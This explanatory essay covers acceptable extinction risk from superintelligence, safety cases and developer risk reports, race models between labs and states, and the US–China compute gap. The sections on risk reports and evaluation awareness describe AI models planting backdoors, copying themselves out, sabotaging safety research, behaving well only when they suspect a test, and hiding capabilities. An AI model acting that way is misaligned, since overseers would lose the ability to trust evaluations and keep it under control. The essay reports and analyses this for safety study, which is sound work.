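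Another reply is that this reasoning makes every safety argument hopeless, since any argument might be wrong. Ord and colleagues answer that a second, independent argument helps a lot. If two arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million. If the risk is 1% when both are flawed, the second term falls to 1 in 100 million, about the level Russell wants.

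But the arguments have to be independent. If there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that both rest on the same false assumption, the risk goes back up to about 1 in a million. The theoretical argument that colliders are safe and the evidence from cosmic rays rest on quite different assumptions, but nearly every argument that an AI model is safe assumes that its developers would notice if it were hiding something.

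Ord and colleagues also divide an argument into its background theory, its model of the particular case, and its calculations. Physicists have tested the theory behind colliders for decades, but AI researchers have no accepted theory of what a system smarter than its makers will do, so the background theory is the weakest part of a safety argument for superintelligence. If, for example, such an argument has a 10% chance of being flawed, and the risk would be 10% if it were, the total risk is at least 1%, however low the argument's own estimate is.

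### What a safety case contains

Operators of British nuclear plants have to write a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Its writers divide one overall claim into smaller claims until each rests on evidence that somebody can check, and they state their assumptions. A safety case for an AI model can rest on evidence that the model isn't able to cause a catastrophe, that it wouldn't try, or that safeguards would stop it.

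Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is a good example of this in practice. Its section on misalignment covers Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2. The report describes eight ways in which a misaligned model inside a company or government could make a later catastrophe more likely. For example, a model could deliberately do poor safety research, plant a backdoor for its successors, or copy itself to outside computers. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a LessWrong essay, goes through the report's argument in detail.

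The report considers three kinds of accidental misalignment. The risk from each is roughly the chance that it exists, times the harm it could do, times the chance that nobody stops it.

| Kind of misalignment | How likely or harmful it is | Whether safeguards would stop the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Already known | Observed, but expected harm is "low" | "likely to be mitigated" |
| Unknown, severe and present in most situations | "very unlikely" | "somewhat likely to be mitigated" |
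| Unknown, severe and present only in some situations | Expected harm is "low" | "likely to be mitigated" |

Most of this depends on the report's first claim, that models "are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", meaning that they probably can't plan and carry out something harmful without the company noticing. Finding no signs of serious misalignment is good evidence that there isn't any if this claim is true, but very weak evidence otherwise. The first limitation Anthropic lists is that models "might have stronger covert capabilities than we believe".

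Probabilities stated in words are hard to combine into an overall risk. One part of the argument about safeguards has four steps: a model that tried to do harm would probably try several times, some attempts would probably happen where the company is monitoring, the monitors would probably catch at least one, and the company would then probably fix the problem. If each "probably" means 90%, all four steps hold about 66% of the time. "Very unlikely" could mean 1 in 20 or 1 in 10,000, so a reader could accept every claim and still not know whether the risk is within a factor of a thousand of Russell's limit.

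The LessWrong essay praises Anthropic for trying to make its reasoning explicit, but calls many of the arguments "hand-wavy". For instance, the argument that the eight pathways are enough is more or less that the company thought hard and couldn't come up with others. This weakness isn't unique to Anthropic. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that the methods used for reactors and aircraft assume that engineers can list the ways a system might fail. The European Union's code of practice tells developers to use "state of the art" risk modelling, but there is no agreement on what that is.

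### What the developers conclude

Anthropic's descriptions of the risk from its models have become less reassuring. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) judged the risk from that summer's models "very low, but not fully negligible". In February 2026, Anthropic rated the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 "very low but not negligible", and in April it rated the risk from Mythos Preview "very low, but higher than" the risk from earlier models. In August it raised its rating for misalignment risk to "low", a change that *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (Axios, 2026) attributes to recent cybersecurity incidents.

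None of these reports calls the risk negligible, and two say it isn't. The reports also cover only existing models, which are much weaker than a superintelligence. Hubinger, who reviewed the 2025 report for Anthropic, says the company does not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence.

The August report also gives some idea of how often such assessments are wrong. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the personal blog ai.rud.is, the company disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in one of its filters against chemical and biological misuse, and had to revise its rating for that threat retroactively. The report covers only four kinds of threat, so this is one mistake in a very small number of ratings. It would be strange to assume that the rest have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a flaw.

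Outside reviewers have mostly accepted the conclusions and criticised the reasoning. The February report claimed that the risk from automating research was very low. *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, says that the report does not adequately support this claim. METR had much more access to internal data for its second review. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

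METR also reviewed the argument about misalignment. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* says METR questioned the method but affirmed that the risk is low. The review is weaker evidence than it sounds. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) say in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. They could therefore find gaps in the argument but couldn't check the facts. They add that Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions.

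### When the model knows it's a test

All of this evidence gets weaker if models can tell when people are testing them, because a model could then behave well in tests and badly elsewhere.

Models are getting better at recognizing when they are being tested. In an AISI test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

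Suppose, pessimistically, that a model always behaves well when it suspects a test, so that only the 4% of trials in which it doesn't suspect one count as evidence. Three million clean trials would then provide only 120,000 useful ones, enough to show only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 40,000.

The real effect could be much smaller, because a model that suspects a test may still do what it would have done anyway. Anthropic tries to study this by examining the model's internal workings. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43% of the company's automated audits of Mythos 5.2, the model treated the situation as a test and seemed to let this influence a substantive choice, compared with 32% for Opus 5, an earlier model. cheema complains that the company gives little or no estimate of how the model's behavior changed as a result,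 or even in which direction. Without that estimate, outsiders can't correct the test results, and the 43% is hard to interpret.

Models could also deliberately do badly on tests. In *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Kumari describes Anthropic's concern that a model might hide dangerous abilities to improve its chances of being released or to face less monitoring. More realistic tests help, but a test that gave a superintelligence a real opportunity to seize power would itself risk catastrophe.

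### If nobody can show it

Some people conclude that nobody should build superintelligence. An essay quoted in Shapira's *Talking AI Doom with Dr. Claire Berlinski & Friends* argues that AI can at best be made safer, never 100% safe, and that this isn't good enough when humanity is at stake. David Krueger, who runs a non-profit concerned with AI risk, told the Los Angeles Times that "We need to stop AI now" instead of waiting for more signs of danger. Governments have sometimes reasoned this way about other technologies. Jackson and colleagues note that the treaties on chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines treat some risks as intolerable in themselves, so the bans apply without anyone having to calculate a probability.

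The argument against building superintelligence is stronger when it sets a specific limit on risk, since nothing is completely safe. Anyone whose limit is 1 in a million, or even 1 in 10,000, has to oppose building it for now, whether or not they believe the risk is high, because no available method could show that the risk is that low.

Others think that a standard nobody can meet is useless, and that governments should require specific safeguards instead. Aviation offers some support for this. Regulators want catastrophic failures to be rarer than 1 in a billion flight hours, but they don't ask manufacturers to prove a failure probability for software errors, because they accept that nobody can. Instead, they require a stricter development process for the software that matters most. A similar rule for AI could require monitoring, secure containment and outside reviewers who can see the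 internal data. An inspector can check whether a company has done these things, but can't check a claim that the risk is 1 in 100 million.

It's also feasible to test whether safeguards meet modest targets. If a red team (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) makes 299 independent attempts to get harmful actions past the monitors, and the monitors catch them all, we can be 95% confident that the monitors miss fewer than 1% of such attempts.

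But people and present-day models make the attempts in such a test, and a superintelligence would presumably try something they hadn't thought of. Airliners also flew for many millions of hours, which showed whether the process worked. Investigators studied every crash, and regulators changed the rules. With superintelligence, the first serious failure might leave nobody to investigate it.

A list of required safeguards therefore doesn't settle how much risk to accept. A company could comply with every item, and its own staff could still put the chance of extinction at 10%. Regulators who let it go ahead would be either accepting a risk of that size or deciding that the staff are wrong. People who would accept a risk of a few percent, which is acceptable under some of Jones's and Bostrom's models, may find this reasonable, but they can't yet show that the risk is that low either.

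## How does competition raise the risk developers accept?

The planners in Jones's and Bostrom's models can take as long as they like, because nobody else is trying to build superintelligence. Real developers have rivals, and one that delays for safety may be overtaken. In most formal models of such races, competition makes developers accept more risk than a single planner would. The models differ on how much more, and on whether a bigger danger would make anyone slow down.

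### When safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a model that many later models build on. In it, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose safety level s, its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, whatever precautions the losers took.

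A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the two teams. The teams don't care who wins when e is 0, and a rival's success is as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

Armstrong and colleagues look for the equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team could gain by changing only its own. Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, the leader is ahead by 0.3, and enmity is 1. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, the other team can overtake it by choosing just under 0.2. The other team would then have almost a 20% chance of success, which is better for it than losing, which it values at zero. The leader therefore has to cut its safety level to 0.3, where the other team could win only by taking no precautions. The leader wins, with a 70% chance of disaster. If enmity is 0.5, the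 leader can choose a safety level of 0.6, and the risk falls to 40%.

Each team might instead know only its own capability, in which case weak teams cut safety the most. Teams might not know even their own capability, for example when nobody can tell which approach to AI will work. The table applies the model's formulas to the case where µ is 2, meaning the gap between the best and worst possible teams is twice what a team could gain by dropping all its precautions.

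| What each team knows | 2 teams, enmity 1 | 5 teams, enmity 1 | 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 5 teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Lower enmity always reduces the risk of disaster. More teams usually increase it, except when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than corner-cutting. For example, if µ is 5 and enmity is 0.5, the risk is 3% with two teams but 1.3% with five, because only weak teams take risks and the most capable of five teams is rarely weak.

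Nobody knows the right value of µ for AI, so these percentages aren't forecasts. In the model, a disaster is also never worse than losing to a bitter enemy. Someone who thinks extinction is much worse than a rival's victory would choose more safety than these teams do.

### Luck and laggards

In that model the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds an element of chance. Its "decisiveness" parameter sets how much a small advantage matters. A state whose score is 0.1 higher than its rival's wins 52% of the time when decisiveness is 1, and 73% of the time when it is 10. Cutting corners improves a state's chances of winning more when decisiveness is high, so such races are usually more dangerous.

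Luck also changes the effect of knowing a rival's capability. A state that learns it is far behind may stop cutting corners, while one that learns it is close may abandon most of its precautions. In the main example, where enmity is 0.9, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge until decisiveness reaches about 6. Openness therefore helps early on, when nobody knows which research will succeed, but can increase the risk near the end of the race. The risk is higher still if the loser's system can also cause a disaster, because each state then gets only part of the benefit of its own precautions and so takes fewer of them.

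*Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), models a race in which states can wait until they learn how to use a technology safely. If the states are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard waits unless it catches up. A capable laggard facing a bitter enemy may gamble on a system it doesn't understand, since it has little other chance of winning. Catching up lowers the risk in that case, so a close race is not always the most dangerous kind.

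Partial progress on safety can also raise the actual risk of disaster in this model. Suppose the most powerful version of a technology has a 30% chance of causing a disaster, and nobody dares to use it. If research cuts that chance to 15% and a state then uses it, the actual risk rises from zero to 15%.

### How much difference could a common rule make?

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to quantify a race between three companies. The companies start with AI that automates machine-learning engineering and finish with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at one company would destroy all three, but each considers only its own loss when deciding how fast to go. Each also wants to finish first, because the winner gets most of the market.

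Racing companies take 18 months and run a 75% risk of catastrophe. Under the common rule that is best for all three together, they take 69 months and run a 4.1% risk. Requiring every company to use 25% of its computing power for safety, instead of 5%, lowers the racing risk only to 54%. If one company slows down alone, its rivals slow only part of the way, so this achieves much less than a rule that binds all three. The companies would slow to the coordinated pace if each published its findings immediately, because none could then get ahead. But real releases are late and incomplete, and they also help foreign rivals.

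The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. Gan set the strength of the competition so that the companies would race at that speed. The 69 months and the 4.1% are results, but they depend on another assumption about how quickly safety research reduces the risk. So if more time improves safety, the model gives a reason to prefer common rules to individual restraint, but it doesn't show how large the benefit would be.

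Currie's (2026) draft thesis, *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races*, adds a race to Jones's growth model. With logarithmic utility, Jones's planner accepted a 33% risk of extinction. Suppose instead that two teams compete, the loser consumes 30% less than the winner, and the leader is ahead by the equivalent of 1.8 years of AI use. The leader then has to go so far to discourage the other team that the risk reaches 75%. With twice that lead, it could stop at the planner's 33% and still win. In both this model and the original, a large enough lead lets the leader be as careful as it wants.

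### Should you build if a rival might?

The same reasoning can be reduced to a simple rule for one developer or country. The rule and its numbers are only an illustration.

Count extinction as a loss of 1. Building now has a probability p of causing it. If you wait, a rival builds first with probability r. The rival's system causes extinction with probability q, and if it doesn't, the rival's victory costs you d. If no rival builds first, you build later at almost no risk. The expected loss from waiting is r(q + (1 − q)d), so building now is better if

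p < r(q + (1 − q)d)

Suppose q is 0.3, and living under a victorious rival would be a fifth as bad as extinction, so d is 0.2. If there is a 50% chance that the rival builds first, building is the better choice at any risk below 22%. If that chance is 10%, the limit falls to 4.4%.

| Chance that a rival builds first | Limit if d = 0 | d = 0.2 | d = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3% | 4.4% | 10% |
| 50% | 15% | 22% | 50% |
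| 90% | 27% | 39.6% | 90% |

Even someone who doesn't mind the rival winning (d = 0) should accept a risk of up to 15% when r is 50%, because the rival might kill everyone. The rule allows you to take more risk the more reckless you think your rival is, and it can lead people to take a 22% risk of extinction that they find appalling.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) opposes racing but gives an example in which the United States chooses to build superintelligence. The United States thinks that building it has a 10% chance of causing a loss of control that threatens human survival. If the United States holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, and the United States considers Chinese dominance as bad as loss of control. In the rule, d is therefore 1 and the limit is 20%. The 10% risk is below that limit, so the United States builds.

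### What breaks the rule

The rule assumes that building first ends the contest. But a first system built in a hurry might not be able to stop the rival, or its owners might not be willing to use it to do so. If there is a 50% chance that the rival builds anyway, with the same 30% risk of catastrophe, the limit in the main example falls from 22% to about 8%.

It also treats r as fixed, when r may depend on what you do. In an essay written at the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz argues that an American project to gain a decisive advantage could provoke the Chinese project it was meant to beat. Suppose a rival has only a 10% chance of building first if you hold back. The expected loss from waiting is then 0.044. If starting your own project raises that chance to 40%, the expected loss rises to 0.176, four times as much, even if your own system would be perfectly safe.

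The rival may be using the same rule. If two countries each put their own risk at 20%, the other's at 30%, and the chance of the other building first at 50%, both will build because 20% is below the limit of 22%. Each is right that the other might build first, but only because the other is making the same calculation. At least one of them is wrong to think it is the more careful one.

People also tend to overestimate their rivals. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe how the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union might have hundreds of long-range missiles as early as 1959, and the United States rushed to catch up. By the time it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Albert Einstein, who had urged the American government to investigate atomic weapons,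 said after the war that he would have done nothing if he had known Germany would fail to build a bomb. These cases don't show that fear of a rival is always exaggerated, because they were chosen to illustrate a theory, and the Soviet Union did launch the first satellite.

It is just as easy to exaggerate d. Mateusz points out that the United States was far more powerful than its opponents in Vietnam and Afghanistan but still couldn't impose the governments it wanted. A lead in AI might therefore give a country more bargaining power without letting it rule the world. Currie notes that Japan lost the Second World War, yet by 1980 its income per person was about 77% of America's. These comparisons are weak evidence about a country whose superintelligence could disarm everyone else, but they are a reason not to assume that coming second would be ruinous. If the true values of r and d are both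 half those in the main example, the limit is about 9% instead of 22%.

The rule makes waiting look better than it is because it assumes too little risk from building later. If building later would still carry a 10% risk, the limit on acceptable risk rises from 22% to 27%. It rises further if we count deaths from ordinary causes during the delay.

### Prisoner's dilemma or trust problem?

People who think a race is inevitable often describe it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both stopped. An agreement then has to overcome a constant temptation to cheat. In a trust problem, by contrast, each side would rather hold back unless it expects the other to race, so an agreement only has to convince each side that the other will comply.

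Which of the two applies depends on how bad a catastrophe would be compared with losing. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states. Each can pause, which makes its eventual system safe, or race, which carries a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins. The table uses the paper's formulas to show one state's expected payoffs when the two are equally capable and the winner takes all. In this case, a state that races against a pausing rival wins 82% of the time. A safe victory is worth 1, a safe defeat is worth 0, and a catastrophe is worth −C.

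| Cost of catastrophe (C) | Both pause | It races, rival pauses | It pauses, rival races | Both race | Type of problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.28 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.20 | −0.31 | −0.18 | Trust problem |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.04 | −1.08 | Pausing is always better |

When the loss from a catastrophe is 1, a state gets a higher payoff from racing than from pausing, whatever its rival does. When the loss is 4, a state whose rival pauses gets 0.20 by racing and 0.50 by pausing, so it gains nothing by cheating, but it still prefers to race if its rival is racing. When the loss is 10, it should pause even if its rival races.

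C can be converted into the d of the build-or-wait rule. A d of 0.2 corresponds to a C of 4, which makes the situation a trust problem. It becomes a prisoner's dilemma only if a safe rival victory is more than about 39% as bad as extinction. If it is less than about 10% as bad, pausing is best whatever the rival does. So two people who agree about how dangerous AI is may disagree about whether a race is inevitable, because one thinks foreign domination would be much worse than the other does.

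In a trust problem, pausing can be rational for a state that isn't certain its rival will pause too. When C is 4, pausing is the better choice if the state thinks there is at least a 31% chance that its rival will pause. When C is 2, it needs to be about 79% sure. Katzke and Futerman argue similarly, without these numbers, that inspections could make restraint rational even if they were far from perfect.

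When two states have unequal capabilities, the weaker one has more reason to keep racing. Suppose the stronger state would have a 90% chance of winning if both made the same choice. It should pause, whatever its rival does, once a catastrophe would be about as bad as a safe victory would be good. The weaker state should keep racing until a catastrophe would be 3.7 times as bad as a safe victory would be good, because cutting corners gives it the best chance of winning. The leader may therefore have to offer the weaker state something to get it to pause. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) studies a pact in which the weaker state gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return.

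Roussel and colleagues assume that each state chooses once, that the race ends with the first superintelligence, and that both states see the danger the same way. Real governments can change course and may disagree about the danger.

### The case against racing out of self-interest

Katja Grace, who led the large survey of AI researchers, argued in Time in 2023 that AI is unlike a classic arms race, in which one side can at least get ahead and win. The winner of an AI race may be the AI itself, so rushing can be a mistake even for someone who cares only about themselves.

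Grace compares the situation to a crowd standing on thin ice, with riches on the far shore. Everyone could reach the riches by stepping carefully. One person thinks that sprinting might break the ice and drown everyone, but that Bob might sprint anyway and would probably be less careful about it. Under the build-or-wait rule, running might be the right choice for this person. Grace answers that people on the ice can talk to each other, make commitments and check that others keep them.

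She also asks who would benefit from winning. It matters little to most people whether Meta beats Microsoft, but it may matter a great deal to the companies' researchers and investors, who would therefore accept more risk than the public would. This is a good argument against letting companies decide, but a weaker one against letting governments decide, since many citizens do care whether their own country or a hostile one is ahead.

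The assumptions behind a national race are that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and know this. Katzke and Futerman accept both for the sake of argument, then argue that they make racing extremely dangerous for the country that does it.

If superintelligence could disable a rival's nuclear deterrent, the rival would have reason to attack the data centers before the system was finished. It might use conventional weapons or cyberattacks and hope to keep the war limited. Secrecy wouldn't solve this problem, because a rival that couldn't keep pace by stealing the research would have more reason to attack. Rendall and colleagues add that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to become a war.

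A decisive advantage also makes loss of control more likely and more harmful. A country could probably gain such an advantage only if capabilities improved extremely fast, since rivals would otherwise catch up or intervene. Fast improvement leaves little time to develop ways of controlling the system, and a system able to defeat every other army could also defeat the army of the country that owns it.

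Even if a country avoided war and kept control of its superintelligence, the few people in charge of the system would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies. That would make a coup much easier, so a democracy that raced to protect itself from a foreign dictatorship could become a dictatorship itself.

This argument assumes that superintelligence would give a decisive advantage, but if it wouldn't, there is much less reason to race. The argument shows that mutual restraint would be better for both countries than a race, but not that one country should hold back while the other goes ahead.

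### Once the race has started

The best formal reply is Tan (2025), *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, which analyzes a race already under way. If the rival is going to deploy its system anyway, a country suffers the same catastrophe whether it deploys first or waits, so the size of the catastrophe doesn't affect which option is better for the country.

For example, suppose the first system deployed has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, whoever built it. Winning safely is worth 1, losing safely is worth 0, and a catastrophe is worth −20. Deploying first has an expected value of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20 = −1.1, while waiting for the rival to deploy has an expected value of −2. Both countries therefore rush to deploy, although both expect to be worse off than if nobody had built the system. If a catastrophe were worth −200, the expected values would be −19.1 and −20, so deploying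 first would still be better by 0.9. Tan calls cases like these the "suicide region" and finds that the region grows as the catastrophe gets worse. He also expects that smaller disasters would not stop the race, because the prize for winning would remain.

The result depends on the rival being committed to racing. Suppose instead that a country's restraint might lead the rival to hold back too, giving each an even chance of winning safely later. If a catastrophe means a loss of 20, waiting is the better choice when the chance that the rival holds back is above 36%. A larger loss lowers that threshold, so the size of the catastrophe matters again. Tan notes that an earlier model from RAND, a research organization, allows stable cooperation when the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of going first, but that it describes the choice before a race begins. Gan summarizes another 2026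 model, by Fudenberg and Koh, in which high risk rules out perpetual racing.

Tan suggests making developers liable for unsafe deployment and requiring the winner to share the prize. If the loser got half as much as the winner, the advantage of deploying first in the example would fall from 0.9 to 0.45. Liability is harder to rely on, since no court would be left to enforce it after human extinction, and no court has authority over two rival superpowers.

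A simpler reply to Katzke and Futerman is that the two governments may disagree about the danger. They assume both governments understand the military value of superintelligence, but a government can understand that without taking loss of control seriously. A government that thinks the risk is close to zero has no safety reason to pause, even if it trusts its rival completely. The more worried government would then have to persuade the other of the danger, offer it something in return for restraint, or work out how much it would lose by holding back alone. That loss depends heavily on r, which is low if the rival is many years behind, whatever the rival's government believes.

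## Would a safety delay hand the lead to China?

China is months behind the United States in AI, so Americans who oppose a delay can argue that China has a real chance of building superintelligence first if American companies slow down. This would justify taking more risk only if the delay were long enough to give China the lead and a Chinese lead would be very bad for the world.

### Why people fear a Chinese lead

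In his 2024 essay, Aschenbrenner compared a lead in superintelligence to the coalition's technological lead in the 1991 Gulf War, which let it destroy a large Iraqi army while losing very few soldiers. He thought a lead of one to three years could be just as decisive. He also wanted a long lead for safety reasons, because a country only two months ahead would have no time to spare for safety.

Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) describes the fear in more detail through two scenarios for 2028. In one, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's. In the other, the two countries are about even, and the Chinese Communist Party helps set global rules for AI.

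Anthropic's first worry is repression. Dictators have always needed people to do their spying and arresting, and those people sometimes refuse. AI could do much of this work instead, and a regime that no longer depended on anyone's cooperation might never fall. The Chinese government already uses facial recognition, biometric data and monitoring of communications against minorities in Xinjiang.

The second worry is military. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners a model, Mythos Preview, that can find software weaknesses and combine them into an attack without help. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese company had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to get further into American infrastructure. Better AI would also speed up research on chips, biotechnology and materials, so a lead in AI could grow into a lead in most other technologies that matter in war.

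Anthropic also thinks Chinese developers take fewer precautions. Only three of the 13 top Chinese companies had published any safety test results by 2025. When American government testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. More recently, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking and biology tasks that the non-profit SaferAI gave it. GLM-5.2 is open-weight, so anyone can download it and remove whatever safeguards it has.

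These results are good evidence that criminals would find Chinese models more useful, but much weaker evidence that China is more likely to lose control of a superintelligence, because a model can refuse every malicious request and still be misaligned.

Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies and would benefit from the restrictions it recommends, though that doesn't make it wrong about Xinjiang. But its good scenario assumes that American systems do what their owners want, which Anthropic's own researchers say they can't yet guarantee for superintelligence.

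One commenter on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander's blog, would rather have superintelligence under American control than under the Chinese Communist Party, but would prefer either to a superintelligence that nobody controls. Someone with these preferences could still favor a delay. Suppose a delay would cut the chance of losing control from 20% to 10%, whichever country wins, but raise China's chance of winning from 10% to 30%. The delay would be the better choice if a Chinese victory was less than about half as bad as losing control.

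Another commenter, writing from outside both countries, doubts that the current American government cares much about the rights of its opponents or of foreigners. Katzke and Futerman warn that the few people in charge of a superintelligence could turn it on their own citizens. Both are reasons to think an American victory would be less good than Anthropic expects. But the two governments still differ, because American voters can remove their leaders and Chinese citizens can't.

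Coming second might also make little difference. In Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, Alexander points out that nobody "won" electricity in any lasting sense. Edison got rich, the balance of power stayed roughly the same, and every developed country now has electric light. A Chinese lead is frightening only if AI is far more powerful than electricity.

### How far behind is China?

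The shortest recent estimate comes from Sebastian Raschka, an engineer who researches language models. According to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, a Japanese summary of his analysis, Raschka takes an open-weight model's score on a fixed set of benchmarks and finds when a closed model (one that people can use only through its developer) first scored as high. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier.

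The gap was only 64 days when Kimi K3.1 Pro came out. It has grown by a day every day since and will shrink again when a better open-weight model appears, so a figure like this depends partly on who released a model most recently.

The gap is longer for hacking, which is covered in both AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and *Open-weight models*, by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI also tracks general ability. ChinaTalk's December 2026 analysis, *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, adds two months to Epoch AI's average lag for Chinese models, because American companies often keep their best models to themselves before releasing them.

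| What is compared | Period | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Best open-weight and closed models, general ability (Raschka) | 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Best open-weight and closed models, general ability (Epoch AI) | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Open-weight and closed models, hacking (AISI) | July 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Open-weight and closed models, hacking (Epoch AI) | October 2026 | 6–7 months |
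| Chinese and American models, general ability (Epoch AI's average) | Several years | about 7 months |
| The same, allowing for unreleased American models (ChinaTalk) | December 2026 | about 9 months |

The true gap could be smaller than nine months, because some Chinese companies have also begun to keep their best models private. But nothing in the table suggests that China has caught up or is two years behind.

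The comparison is very different for computing power. Epoch AI studied satellite photographs of a Huawei data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China. It estimated the site's electricity use from the cooling equipment, then the number of chips inside. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the site's computing capacity at the equivalent of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, this is 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

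China is short of chips, not electricity. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports that Nvidia's newest chips do about 2.5 times as much work per unit of power, so a Chinese site would get only 40% as much computing from the same electricity supply. Huawei also can't make enough chips, mainly because it lacks the fast memory they need. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much of this memory as China could supply in 2028, its output would be about 11% of Nvidia's. In 2024, by contrast, Aschenbrenner expected that chips would stop being the main obstacle and that China might win by building power plants and data centers faster.

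The national gap in AI computing power is similar to the gap between the two data centers. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, estimates that the leading American companies have about 16 times as much of it as their Chinese rivals, even counting what the Chinese companies rent abroad.

### Why 16 times the computing power is worth only half a year

Each step up in capability takes a multiple of the computing power of the last, so a huge advantage in chips gives a fairly modest lead in time. IFP calculates from past trends that a 16-fold advantage should put American companies about 13 months ahead. That is a little over three months for each of the four doublings.

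IFP estimates that Chinese companies win back about half of the 13 months through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. American companies use a lot of computing power to let their models learn by trial and error, and a company that copies the answers can skip much of that computation. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports that DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples written by its own largest model, and the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that five Chinese companies had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months.

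The United States can have both a lead of six and a half months and an advantage of 16 to 1. The lead is the better guide to when China will have a model as good as today's best American one, and the 16-to-1 advantage is the better guide to what would happen after that. If both countries had equally good models and used them to do AI research, American companies could run about 16 times as many copies. A Chinese company that caught up during an American pause would therefore struggle to keep up once the pause ended. That makes a temporary loss of the lead much less serious, unless the first superintelligence decides the competition within weeks.

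The US government has tried to widen the compute gap further. For years, its export rules covered selling advanced chips but not renting them, and Chinese companies trained some of their best models in data centers in Southeast Asia. A bill to close this loophole passed the House of Representatives but met resistance from industry and foreign governments, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). The Commerce Department then issued its own rule, which since 19 November 2026 has required companies to have a license for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese firms.

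The rule may already be having an effect. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* says that Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, has reportedly postponed releases because it has fewer chips to use, and that data centers in the region have idle capacity. The article suggests the gap could grow to nine months if American companies also stop distillation.

IFP's figures suggest a smaller effect from the rule itself. Before the rule came in, ServerNews reported IFP's forecast that China would have the equivalent of 8.8 million H100s by the end of 2027, including 2.8 million rented remotely. Losing all the rented chips would leave 6 million and, at three months per doubling, set China back by a little under two months. The loss could be larger for frontier companies, which rely heavily on rented American chips, and much smaller if they find ways around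 the rule.

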